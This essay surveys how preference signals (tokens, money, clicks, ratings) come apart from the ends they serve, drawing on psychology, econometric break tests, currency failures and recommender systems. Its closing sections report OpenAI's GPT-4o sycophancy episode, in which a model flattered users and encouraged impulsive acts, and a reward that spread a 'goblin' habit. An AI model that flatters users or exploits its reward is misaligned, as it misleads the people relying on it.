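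If people behave the same way, which these experiments can't establish, someone who no longer likes the canteen's meals might keep collecting tokens but stop handing them in. The choice rule used so far assumes that when the meal's worth falls to 1.05, the share choosing the token falls at once to 27%, but a person who hasn't eaten the meal since their tastes changed could stay at 96%. A learner that sees no change could wait until the person next eats the meal, then compare their choices before and after.

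### Noticing a change through noise

How long people hold an outdated belief about the link between a means and its end depends on how well they detect change. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well 40 people at the University of Chicago did this. Participants watched a computer draw ten balls, starting with an urn of mostly red balls. Before any draw, the computer could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each ball, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch, so Bayes' rule gave an exact correct probability.

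The researchers varied how different the urns were and how likely a switch was. They predicted that people would focus on the balls and neglect the system that produced them. People would then underreact when the evidence was clear and switches were common, and be more prone to overreact when the evidence was weak and switches were rare.

A model fitted to the answers supports this. When a blue ball was 9 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one, people treated it as about 5.6 times as likely. When it was only 1.5 times as likely, they treated it as about 2.1 times as likely. They also treated a 20% chance of a switch as roughly 10%, and a 2% chance as 3.4%. They underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the absolute shortfall was greatest where the evidence was clearest and switches most common. But as a share of the correct adjustment, that shortfall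 was no greater than the one in the condition with the weakest evidence and the rarest switches, so the fitted model is better evidence for the pattern. Practice helped early on, but the neglect persisted to the end of the experiment.

A failed exchange is 18 times as likely after the token's link breaks as before, so it is stronger evidence than any ball in the experiment. People would therefore probably give each failure too little weight. A learner that assumed the person was updating by Bayes' rule would think they had noticed the break before they actually had. If they kept seeking the token, the learner could then wrongly conclude that they valued it as an end.

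People do adjust to how changeable their surroundings are. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, had 18 people guess repeatedly whether blue or green would pay off. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. The researchers estimated each person's learning rate α in a simple rule:

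new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

Learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, and in both phases the average was close to that of an ideal Bayesian learner. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 0.95 for the token exchange, and its success rate falls to 0.10. With α at 0.05, their estimate takes about 29 exchanges on average to fall below 0.30, where the snack becomes the better choice. With α at 0.2, it takes about 7. Both rates are illustrative, but they suggest that people will be slowest to give up a means that has worked reliably for years.

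The two studies seem to disagree about how well people adjust to changing odds. One possible reason is that Behrens and colleagues let people learn from experience how stable the odds were, while Massey and Wu showed them the chance of a switch as a number on a screen. The disagreement is also partly a matter of degree, since people in Massey and Wu's urn experiment responded to the system in the right direction but not enough. Anyone watching a real exchange is closer to the situation Behrens and colleagues studied, because they aren't told the probability that the exchange will fail.

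### Working for points

People sometimes pursue a means at the expense of its end, even when they know exactly what the means will get them. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a medium as a token, such as points or money, that has no value in itself but that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort and can trade for something they want.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to earn vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to earn pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. Another group could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven. Vanilla required at least 50 points and pistachio required 100, so the two tasks still led to the same ice creams, but more than half chose the longer task.

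According to the paper, the effect occurs because points can make a poor option look advantageous, make an uncertain outcome look certain, or hide diminishing returns. For example, points may rise steadily with effort while the benefit of what they buy grows more and more slowly. Spiller and Ariely (2020) connect this with how people respond to changes in nominal prices and wages even when the real amounts stay the same.

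A preference learner would misinterpret the ice cream choices. Under the noisy choice rule with a noise parameter of 2, the rise in the share of students choosing the longer task, from a quarter to more than half, implies that the task's apparent value rose by at least 2.2. A learner given the value of both flavours would have to attribute that gain to the extra 40 points, as if the students liked points for their own sake. Yet the link between points and ice cream was intact, and no student held an outdated belief about the exchange. Detecting the error requires data on choices between the outcomes themselves, with no points involved.

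### Telling an end from a habit or an outdated belief

If a person goes on taking tokens after the exchange fails, they may want tokens for their own sake, they may be acting from habit, or they may not know about the failure. The two-environment calculation can't separate a habit from an end, even for someone who is fully informed. Suppose habit adds a constant 1.5 to the log-odds of taking the token, so that the person takes it 99% of the time before the failure and 62% after. Solving the two equations then gives the correct worth for the meal, 10, but also gives the token a worth of 3 in itself, all of which is due to habit.

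The laboratory work suggests observations that would separate the three explanations. The table gives the predictions for each.

| Why the person still takes the token | Answer to "If you had the meal anyway, would you still want the token?" | Choice once they know the exchange has failed | The same choice in an unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want tokens for their own sake | Yes | Token | Token |
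| Habit | No | Token, at least for a while | Snack |
| Outdated belief | No | Snack | Snack |

Telling the person that the means no longer works is the most useful step, because it corrects an outdated belief and also helps them. Telling them directly is better than letting them watch a few failures, since people tend to underreact to clear evidence. If they carry on, changing the setting shows whether they are acting from habit or value the means as an end. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit didn't predict what people ate in a meeting room.

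The question about the meal takes less effort but is less reliable, because people have limited insight into their own habits. Still, someone who says they have no use for a token but takes one anyway after hearing that the exchange has closed is probably acting from habit. The learner should then leave the token's reward at 0 and stop fetching tokens for the person, while still predicting that the person will take them.

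## Economic records of regime change and failing currencies

Economic records cover changes that governments, banks and shoppers made for their own reasons, rather than changes that researchers planned and timed in a laboratory. Several changes often happened at once, and economists sometimes needed years to work out when one had begun. The records are useful because money is the most familiar means to other ends, and because economists have often had to judge whether a relation in old data still holds. They use the word "regime" for a period in which such relations stay stable.

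### Why a fitted relation can fail under a new policy

By the early 1970s, economists were advising governments with the help of large statistical models. They fitted equations to past data on spending, investment and prices, then ran the same equations forward under a new policy. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the results were worthless as a guide to policy. The equations summarise people's decision rules, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. People choose those rules to suit their circumstances, including what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the rules. In slightly simplified notation, Lucas wrote the economy as

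y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x contains the policy variables, and ε is a random shock. The parameters θ describe how people behave, and λ describes the rule the government uses to set x. Lucas argued that θ depends on λ, whereas standard practice had treated θ as fixed.

One example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Governments offer it temporarily to fight recessions, and firms that expect it to end buy sooner, but economists had estimated its effect as if every change were permanent. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always brief credit would raise the amount of equipment firms want about seven times as much as a permanent credit would. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. The equipment is equally useful to the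 firms in every case, so the difference comes only from their expectations.

In the token example, taking the token 96% of the time is a decision rule that suits an exchange that works 95% of the time. A learner that carried this rule over to an exchange that works 10% of the time would be making the mistake Lucas described.

Economic forecasters often refitted their equations and adjusted the constants after each run of errors, which kept the next quarter's forecasts accurate. Lucas accepted that these forecasts were good but argued that their accuracy was no evidence about the effects of a different policy. Similarly, a preference learner that keeps updating its estimate of how often a person takes the token may predict the next choice well without learning what the token is for.

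Lucas also thought that economists have some hope of predicting how people will respond to a new rule if the government announces it and people understand it. If the government changes course without explanation, people find out gradually, and Lucas expected their behaviour to shift in ways that nobody could predict from past data. A learner should therefore trust its forecasts least while people are still discovering that a link has broken.

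### Testing whether a relation survives

Lucas showed that a relation may change with policy, but not whether a particular relation does. In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard made that question testable. Suppose an equation predicts an outcome y from a variable x. They call x weakly exogenous if economists can estimate the equation without modelling how x is generated and lose no information by doing so. They call x super exogenous if, in addition, the equation's parameters stay the same when the process that generates x changes. Super exogeneity is a form of causal invariance. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, by Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, illustrates its use with a small model of the demand for money in the United Kingdom.

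A common version of the test has three steps:

1. Model how x changes over time, and find the dates at which that process shifted.
2. Add an indicator for each of those dates to the equation that predicts y from x.
3. Reject super exogeneity if the indicators improve the predictions.

In the token example, an equation predicting satisfaction from meals would pass this test after the exchange failed, but one predicting it from tokens would not. If the exchange had always worked equally well, both would pass.

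Economists disagree about what it means when a test finds no sign of the Lucas critique. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the published evidence in 1995 and found almost none that the critique mattered in practice. Jesper Lindé responded in 2001 by simulating economies in which the critique was true by construction, and the tests often failed to detect it in samples of ordinary length. His result suggests that passing such a test is weak evidence against the critique unless the record is long and policy changed a lot.

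### Dating a break in a finished record

Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, is for an economist who already knows when a break might have happened. The economist fits the equation to the whole record, then separately to the data before and after that date. Let S be the sum of squared errors for the whole record, and S₁ and S₂ the sums for the two parts. With n observations and k parameters, the test statistic is

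F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Separate fits always reduce the errors, and F shows whether the reduction is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a person gets 19 meals from 20 tokens before a certain date and 2 meals from 20 tokens after it. If each meal counts as 10 and each failure as 0, S is 997.5, S₁ is 95 and S₂ is 180. F is then about 100, and any value above 4.1 rejects stability at the 5% level. The test needs enough data on both sides of the date. Its usual form also assumes that the errors have the same spread in both parts, which is only roughly true here.

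An economist who picks the most suspicious date from the data and then applies Chow's test will find too many breaks. In 1993, Donald Andrews solved this problem by calculating Chow's statistic for every date in the middle of the record and comparing the largest with a higher threshold that accounts for the search. With one parameter and a long record, the threshold rises from 3.8 to about 8.7 if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. In a record of 100 exchanges, such a search can't find a break in the last 15.

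Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. An economist using their method sets a minimum length for each regime and finds the dates that give the smallest total error for one break, two breaks and so on. A test then shows whether each extra break improves the fit by more than chance would. A record of 100 observations has 5,050 possible segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and reuse the results for every combination of dates.

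These methods can date a large break precisely. If the exchange's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and the learner knows both rates and has plenty of data from before and after the break, the best-fitting date is exactly right about 80% of the time.

James Hamilton's 1989 model describes relations that switch back and forth between a few regimes. Hamilton applied it to the growth of the US economy, which alternates between expansions and recessions. The model gives each regime a probability and updates it after every observation, much as Adams and MacKay's algorithm updates the probability of each run length. Unlike their algorithm, Hamilton's model keeps its estimates for each regime, so it doesn't have to start again when an old one returns. The economist has to choose the number of regimes.

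Suppose a working exchange has a 1% chance of breaking before each use, and a broken one has a 10% chance of working again. After a long run of successes, one failure raises the probability that the exchange is broken to 17%, a second in a row raises it to 77%, and a third raises it to 98%. After the third failure, the learner can also revise the probability that the exchange was already broken at the first failure from 17% to 93%.

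Dating a past break is easier than noticing one as it happens, mainly because later observations help to interpret earlier ones. Someone studying the past can also wait for corrected data and run a test once, instead of having to decide again after every observation.

### Watching for a break as data arrive

Repeating a one-off test whenever new data arrive produces too many false alarms. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a way round this in 1996. In one version, the economist takes these steps:

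1. Fit the equation to a historical period that was stable.
2. Add each new prediction error to a running total.
3. Raise an alarm if the total leaves a band that widens over time.

The band widens just fast enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5%, however long monitoring lasts. Late breaks therefore take longer to detect, because the band is wide by then. CUSUM detects late changes as quickly as early ones, but it will raise a false alarm if monitoring goes on long enough.

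More recent work tries to detect late breaks sooner. Otto and Breitung (2023), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, add up the errors backwards from the newest observation, so that old, stable data don't dilute the evidence. Suppose four exchanges in a row fail after 100 typical ones, leaving the person with 3.8 fewer successes than expected. That shortfall is 1.7 standard deviations over all 104 exchanges, which could be chance, but 8.7 over the last four alone. The threshold has to be higher because the method tries many starting points, but the gain is still large when the break is recent.

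*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method that limits how often false alarms occur without requiring an exact model of the data before or after the change. The method would suit satisfaction ratings, whose distribution a learner rarely knows in advance.

### The case of the missing money

The demand for money in the United States shows how long it can take to recognise a change. M1, the narrowest common measure of money, then consisted of cash and demand deposits, which are bank balances that people can spend by cheque. Until 1974, economists could predict M1 well from national income, interest rates and the amount of money people held in the previous quarter.

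Goldfeld (1976), in *The Case of the Missing Money*, fitted such an equation to data from 1952 to 1973 and used it to forecast the next ten quarters. The table shows five of them, in billions of 1972 dollars. Each quarter's main forecast builds on the previous quarter's forecast, while the errors in the last column come from forecasts that used the previous quarter's true figure.

| Quarter | Actual M1 | Forecast from the end of 1973 | Error | Error when forecasting one quarter ahead |
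|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, first | 244.4 | 245.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1974, fourth | 232.3 | 241.8 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| 1975, second | 228.6 | 242.6 | −14.0 | −1.0 |
| 1975, fourth | 226.1 | 245.4 | −19.4 | −7.0 |
| 1976, second | 227.9 | 250.3 | −22.3 | −3.7 |

By the second quarter of 1976, the main forecast was 9.8% too high. The errors in the last column are much smaller because the equation was corrected with the true figures every quarter. Someone looking only at that column in mid-1975 might have thought the problem was over. Similarly, if a preference learner predicts each choice from the last few choices, its small errors could hide a broken link between a preference and its end.

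All ten short-range errors were in the same direction, which was a warning. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, this would happen once in 512 times. After five quarters, however, the chance of such a run was still 1 in 16. The long-range forecast gave a clearer signal, because it was already 4.1% off after four quarters. An earlier forecast, from the same type of equation that Goldfeld fitted to data ending in mid-1971, was only 2.6% off after ten.

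Economists had reasons to wait, though. Goldfeld notes that the relation had seemed to shift before, and that most of these puzzles had cleared up after the final data revisions. Early in 1976, about two years after the shortfall began, Enzler, Johnson and Paulus (1976) were discussing it at the Federal Reserve. Late that year, Goldfeld formally rejected the hypothesis that the relation was stable, but had too little data to identify a new relation. Goldfeld thought that monetary policymakers could not wait for more observations, though researchers might have to.

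Forecasting the parts of M1 separately helped locate the problem. Forecasts of cash remained reasonably accurate, while the forecast for demand deposits was 14.3% too high by mid-1976. Much of the shortfall came from businesses. Three years later, Porter, Simpson and Mauskopf (1979) still attributed all the weakness in M1 to demand deposits.

A likely cause was that businesses had found ways to manage with less money in their accounts. The theory behind Goldfeld's equation gives the amount of money a person or firm needs as

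M = √(bT / 2r)

T is the value of their transactions, r is the interest they could earn elsewhere, and b is the cost of converting other assets into money. Economists had no good measure of b and assumed it was constant in real terms. If the formula holds exactly, a fall of about 17% in b would account for the whole shortfall in mid-1976. New kinds of savings account and faster ways of collecting payments could both have lowered b, but Goldfeld could not measure their contribution.

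The link held for the businesses, because money in a demand deposit still paid the bills. Their alternatives had become more attractive, as if someone had improved the snack in the token example. But the Federal Reserve used money growth as a means to stable prices and high employment, and the same event weakened that link. The Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Aggregates* explains that a measure of money can guide policy only if it has a stable and predictable relation to spending.

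The broader measure, M2, also includes savings and time deposits. Goldfeld found an M2 equation that passed a stability test and was only 0.8% off in mid-1976, but he distrusted it because it did not fit with the equation for time deposits alone. In 1979, Porter and colleagues used another M2 equation and found a shortfall that began in 1974 and had reached 3.2% by the end of 1975. A stability test applies to one version of an equation, so a different version can produce a different result.

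*Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* (Bernanke, 2006) reports that the Federal Reserve began setting ranges for the growth of M1 and M2 in 1974, just as the relation for M1 was failing. That relation became unpredictable again in the early 1980s, when banks introduced new types of account, and the Federal Reserve dropped its formal targets for M1 in 1987. M2 also became unreliable in the early 1990s, when it grew much more slowly than models predicted. One model based on M2 would have forecast falling prices for 1991 and 1992 if its users had not adjusted it by hand. The Federal Reserve stopped setting ranges for M2 after a legal requirement to report them lapsed in 2000.

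A published diagnosis appeared about two years after the first errors for M1, and formal targets ended about 13 years after those errors. Slow detection explains only part of the longer delay. A 1977 law required the reporting of money targets, so the practice continued after economists came to doubt its basis.

The signals were still hard to read after thirty more years of experience. In late 2003, the M2 money supply shrank at the fastest rate since modern records began in 1959, with no evident effect on prices or spending. Bernanke reports that later data revisions removed part of the fall and that a move into shares may account for another part, but much of it remained unexplained.

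### When the attempt to use a relation breaks it

Britain had a similar failure at about the same time. For decades, the authorities had limited bank lending directly, while the large banks fixed their interest rates by agreement. In 1971 the Bank of England set out a plan to end both practices and rely more on market interest rates. Goodhart (2014), who worked at the Bank at the time, recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that the gaps between interest rates had been fixed for so long that nobody had any data on what would happen when they moved. Once the banks could compete, they bid for deposits, and a broad measure of money grew much faster in 1972 and 1973 than earlier statistical relationships implied. At the end of 1973 the Bank brought back a form of direct control.

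In a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it to control something. Economists now call this Goodhart's law. It resembles Lucas's critique, but adds that trying to exploit a relation can itself break it.

British banks and their customers could respond to such pressure in ways that changed the figures the authorities were watching without bringing about the intended change in credit. Many firms had agreements that let them borrow up to a limit whenever they liked, so they had reason to borrow early if they expected tighter controls. If the authorities required banks to hold more of certain liquid assets, the banks could create some by encouraging customers to borrow through tradable bills instead of ordinary loans.

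International data give the law some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) describes a comparison of developed economies by Andersen, who found that in each country the measure of money that the authorities targeted behaved differently from the other measures. The way central banks chose their targets may have contributed to this. The Federal Reserve was publishing five measures of money by 1971. If a central bank picks the one with the best past fit, some of that fit is probably luck, and the measure will tend to fit less well later even if nobody tries to control it.

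Bernanke doubts that Goodhart's law explains much of what happened in the United States, because the Federal Reserve did not systematically exploit the relation between money and spending, except perhaps from 1979 to 1982. New financial products and deregulation are enough to explain most of the breakdowns in that relation.

A preference learner could break a link by acting on it, as Goodhart described. Suppose the canteen cooks 100 meals a day and people usually bring about 105 tokens, so 95% of exchanges succeed. If a learner notices that tokens lead to meals and doubles the number of tokens people bring, only about 48% of exchanges will succeed. If it multiplies the number by ten, fewer than 10% will. Past exchanges would not show this drop, because nobody had brought that many tokens before.

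### Why money needs other people

A token can be exchanged for a meal because a canteen has agreed to provide one, but most modern money comes with no such promise. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because other people will accept it later, and they accept it for the same reason. Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright set out the standard model of this in 1989.

Suppose a seller can trade goods that cost 4 to produce for a note. The note is worth 10 if the next seller accepts it and nothing otherwise, so the seller should take it if the chance of acceptance is above 0.40. If everyone expects a chance of 0.95, everyone accepts the note, and if everyone expects 0.20, nobody does, so either belief proves correct. Acceptance can therefore survive a moderate loss of confidence but collapse after a slightly larger one, even though the notes have not changed.

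This makes money harder to monitor than a token. People's beliefs about money help determine whether it still buys things, whereas a person's belief about the canteen has no effect on whether it serves meals. The belief that a currency still works would be outdated if only one person held it, but it can keep the currency working if everyone holds it. A system that warns millions of people at once that a currency is about to fail could therefore cause the failure.

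A law affects this process by changing what people expect of one another. It can do so very quickly if everyone hears about it and believes it, as in India in 2016, or hardly at all if people expect others to ignore it, as in Iraq in the 1990s.

### India: the law moved first

On 8 November 2016, India's government announced that 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes, worth about $7.50 and $15, were no longer legal tender. The two notes made up 86% of the cash in circulation by value, and new notes reached people only gradually over the next several months. *Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2018) studies the effects.

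Banks still took the old notes as deposits until 30 December, so the notes kept some value after the announcement. KCUR (2019) describes millions of people leaving their jobs to queue at banks. If someone had a 90% chance of depositing a 500-rupee note in time and counted the wait as a 50-rupee loss, the note was worth 400 rupees to them. A learner that took the announcement literally would have advised them to throw the note away, while one that relied on past purchases would have kept accepting such notes after the deadline.

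The shortage of new notes caused a separate problem. People who had deposited all their old cash still had the money, but often couldn't get notes to pay for things. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared districts that received more and fewer new notes. They estimate that the policy reduced employment and economic activity by at least 2 percentage points in the last quarter of 2016, measuring activity partly by the brightness of lights at night. Bank credit fell by a similar amount. These effects faded over the next few months. People in the districts with the worst shortages also switched faster to cards, electronic wallets and other ways of paying.

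In India, the announcement came first, followed by a rush to exchange notes and then a wider move to substitutes. A learner that monitored only how people paid would have received a strong signal within days, but could have misread it. People were using less cash because they couldn't get it, and those who returned to cash when the new notes arrived had kept the same ends throughout.

### Iraq: the market moved first

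Before the 1991 Gulf War, the British company De La Rue printed Iraq's banknotes. Sanctions then cut off the supply, and Saddam Hussein's government printed its own notes, of poorer quality. Iraqis called the older notes Swiss dinars. Moneyness (2013), a blog about money, gives two explanations for the name. The printing plates may have come from Switzerland, or the dinar may once have had a reputation for stability like that of the Swiss franc.

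For a time both the older notes, known as Swiss dinars, and the newer ones were official money, but traders valued the newer ones less. Moneyness suggests that traders may have feared counterfeits. The government could not improve the new notes, and the discount may have made it look weak. In 1993 it instead stopped recognizing the Swiss dinar as official money.

In the Kurdish areas of northern Iraq, people went on using the Swiss dinar with no government or central bank backing it, and it kept its purchasing power while the official notes lost most of theirs. Nobody could legally print more Swiss dinars, whereas the government could print new notes to pay its bills. *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (King, 2004) uses Iraq's currencies as a case study of how much institutions matter to money. The Swiss dinar may also have kept its value because people thought a later government might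 honour it.

The Cato Institute's *Dinar Plans* reports that in July 2003, after the American-led invasion, the provisional authority announced new notes to replace both Iraqi currencies. People received 150 new dinars for each Swiss dinar, even though it had lost official backing ten years earlier, and only one for each of Saddam Hussein's dinars, which had kept that backing.

In Iraq the discount appeared before the law changed and may have helped cause the change, whereas in India the law changed before people's behaviour did. A learner can't assume that either signal always comes first, so it needs to watch both official announcements and what people will give for the notes.

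Refusals are harder to place in the order because a shopkeeper who turns down a note usually leaves no record, while a discount shows up in prices. A discount also provides more information. If a trader charges 80 in good notes or 100 in suspect ones for the same goods, a suspect note is worth 80% of its face value, and a learner can use that figure directly. Refusals matter more where the law makes shops take every note at face value, because a shop that can't charge more for suspect notes may claim to have run out of goods.

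In India, a learner that judged money by its legal status would have treated notes as worthless while people could still take them to a bank. In northern Iraq, it would have advised a family to give up notes that still bought food and take notes that were losing value.

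## Records of deployed systems whose preference signals stopped working

A signal of what people want can stop being useful when other people change how they respond to it. A recommender system picks posts or videos for each user by predicting whether the user will click, watch or reply, for example, and treats those actions as signs of what the user wants. Several companies have published accounts, with dates, of such a signal failing in ordinary use.

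A click should serve both users, who want something worth reading or watching, and the company, which wants them to come back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains that platforms care mainly about long-run retention and treat engagement as a means to it. A signal can therefore fail users for a while and still serve the company, which may then have little reason to look for a fault.

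### Clicks and the people who learned to attract them

In September 2012, YouTube told its video makers that it had begun to favour videos that kept people watching, because its search and suggestion features had previously aimed at views, which rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks (YouTube, 2012). A later company history gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and finds only fans talking about the match. YouTube says it recognised this problem in 2011. When it added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%.

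Facebook's news feed had the same trouble. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, describe publishers whose headlines told readers almost nothing about the article. These links got many clicks, so Facebook's system showed them to more people and placed them higher. But in a survey, people preferred headlines that let them decide before clicking whether to read on 80% of the time.

Facebook began to check whether people came straight back after clicking, which suggests that they hadn't found what they wanted. It also compared clicks with likes and comments. Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) reported in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that these checks had helped, but that publishers still used clickbait headlines and users still complained. By then, Facebook's staff had classified tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait because they withheld essential information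 or exaggerated. A new filter learned the phrases typical of these headlines and lowered the ranking of sites that kept using such headlines.

Publishers had changed what a click led to because the ranking rewarded clicks, as Goodhart's law would predict, while readers' ends had stayed the same. Suppose 100 people see a plain headline, 5 click, and 4 of those are glad they did. Another 100 see a headline that hides the subject, 15 click, and 3 are glad. A system that ranks by clicks scores the second headline three times as high, although it satisfies fewer people and wastes the time of 12 instead of 1.

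As publishers copy the second headline, total clicks rise. In the token example, a learner that tracked only choices had no evidence of the failure until the person noticed it. Tracking only clicks would have been worse, because the figures would have improved as the link between means and end weakened.

Within months of adopting watch time, YouTube had heard from creators who were making their videos shorter to raise the share that viewers finished, and from others who were making them longer to collect more minutes. It told both groups that the tactic might backfire. People can also regret long viewing, and the company history mentions staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work.

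### Asking people what they thought of it

YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time spent watching as valued only if they give four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the answers everyone else would have given. The company checks these predictions against real answers kept out of the training data, which can reveal when the model has gone out of date.

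Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives a rare measurement of the gap between viewers' behaviour and their stated interests. Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that its earlier rules had classed as a match were matches according to the viewers. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong. The new model still uses the old system's engagement predictions as inputs, but learns how to interpret them.

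In a test with over 10 million users, the new model, which gave more weight to what viewers said, increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%.

Even survey answers are an imperfect signal. YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it still limits recommendations of such videos. That decision depends on a view of what is good for viewers and society, which can't be derived from any measure of satisfaction.

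### Comparing engagement with stated preferences

Outsiders can check a ranking system without the company's help. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based system would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown others like each tweet.

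The table gives the difference between the system's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, whichever side the author opposed | +0.24 |
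| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based system made people spend more time on the site. Their behaviour therefore conflicted with their stated wishes about political tweets, although the two narrowly agreed across all tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by the answers. The re-ranked selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Half the tweets had come from the engagement-based selection, so a platform with a larger pool might get a different result.

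This audit used the chronological timeline as a comparison, which company accounts of failures usually lack. But the audit is a snapshot, so it can't show whether engagement stopped matching what people wanted or never matched it. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

People may also give answers that make them look good. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) tried to reduce this by asking Americans aged 18 to 24 to curate a feed for an invented person. The participants attributed the gap between stated and revealed preferences to algorithms that favoured engagement, while they said they themselves cared about quality. However, a person who clicks out of habit might give the same explanation.

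A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the kind of engagement matters. It compared the values 715 American users said they held with those expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the posts the algorithm promoted from among these, the correlation was −0.15.

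Replies may be part of the cause, because people often reply to argue. Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If every other action had a weight of 1, replies at that weight would supply about two thirds of the total score. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and so receive more of them. They have not tested this loop causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. A replication found a similar difference between the parties, but a slightly positive match for Republicans.

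### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chat assistants learn from ratings in much the same way, and one case is unusually well documented. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts, behavior that researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

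The update passed its offline evaluations, including most of those on behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so relied partly on the same signal that training had just begun to reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, more flattery improves both the reward and the test result. The testers' unease was the only recorded warning that didn't depend on users' approval.

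By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The main change was in how much weight training gave users' ratings relative to everything else. Nothing in the account suggests that a change in the world had broken a link, or that users had begun to want something else. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings score them 5 and 9. With 20% of the weight on ratings, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering one does, by 7.2 to 6.8. Users would rate each reply the same in both cases, so a detector that looked for changes in those ratings would find none.

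*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, attributes the fault to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI also noted that, over the previous year, many more people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That change made flattery more dangerous but doesn't explain why it increased in April.

### Goblins and unwritten code

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a smaller fault that lasted much longer. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and training included a reward for its playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI later examined, that reward also happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

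In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming. After GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious, the company separated its data by personality and found a pattern that the overall average had mostly hidden. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of uses of the word, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

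OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But the habit had already spread to answers given without that personality. Reusing model outputs as training examples probably helped it spread. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause, and correcting the reward didn't undo what other models had already learned from it.

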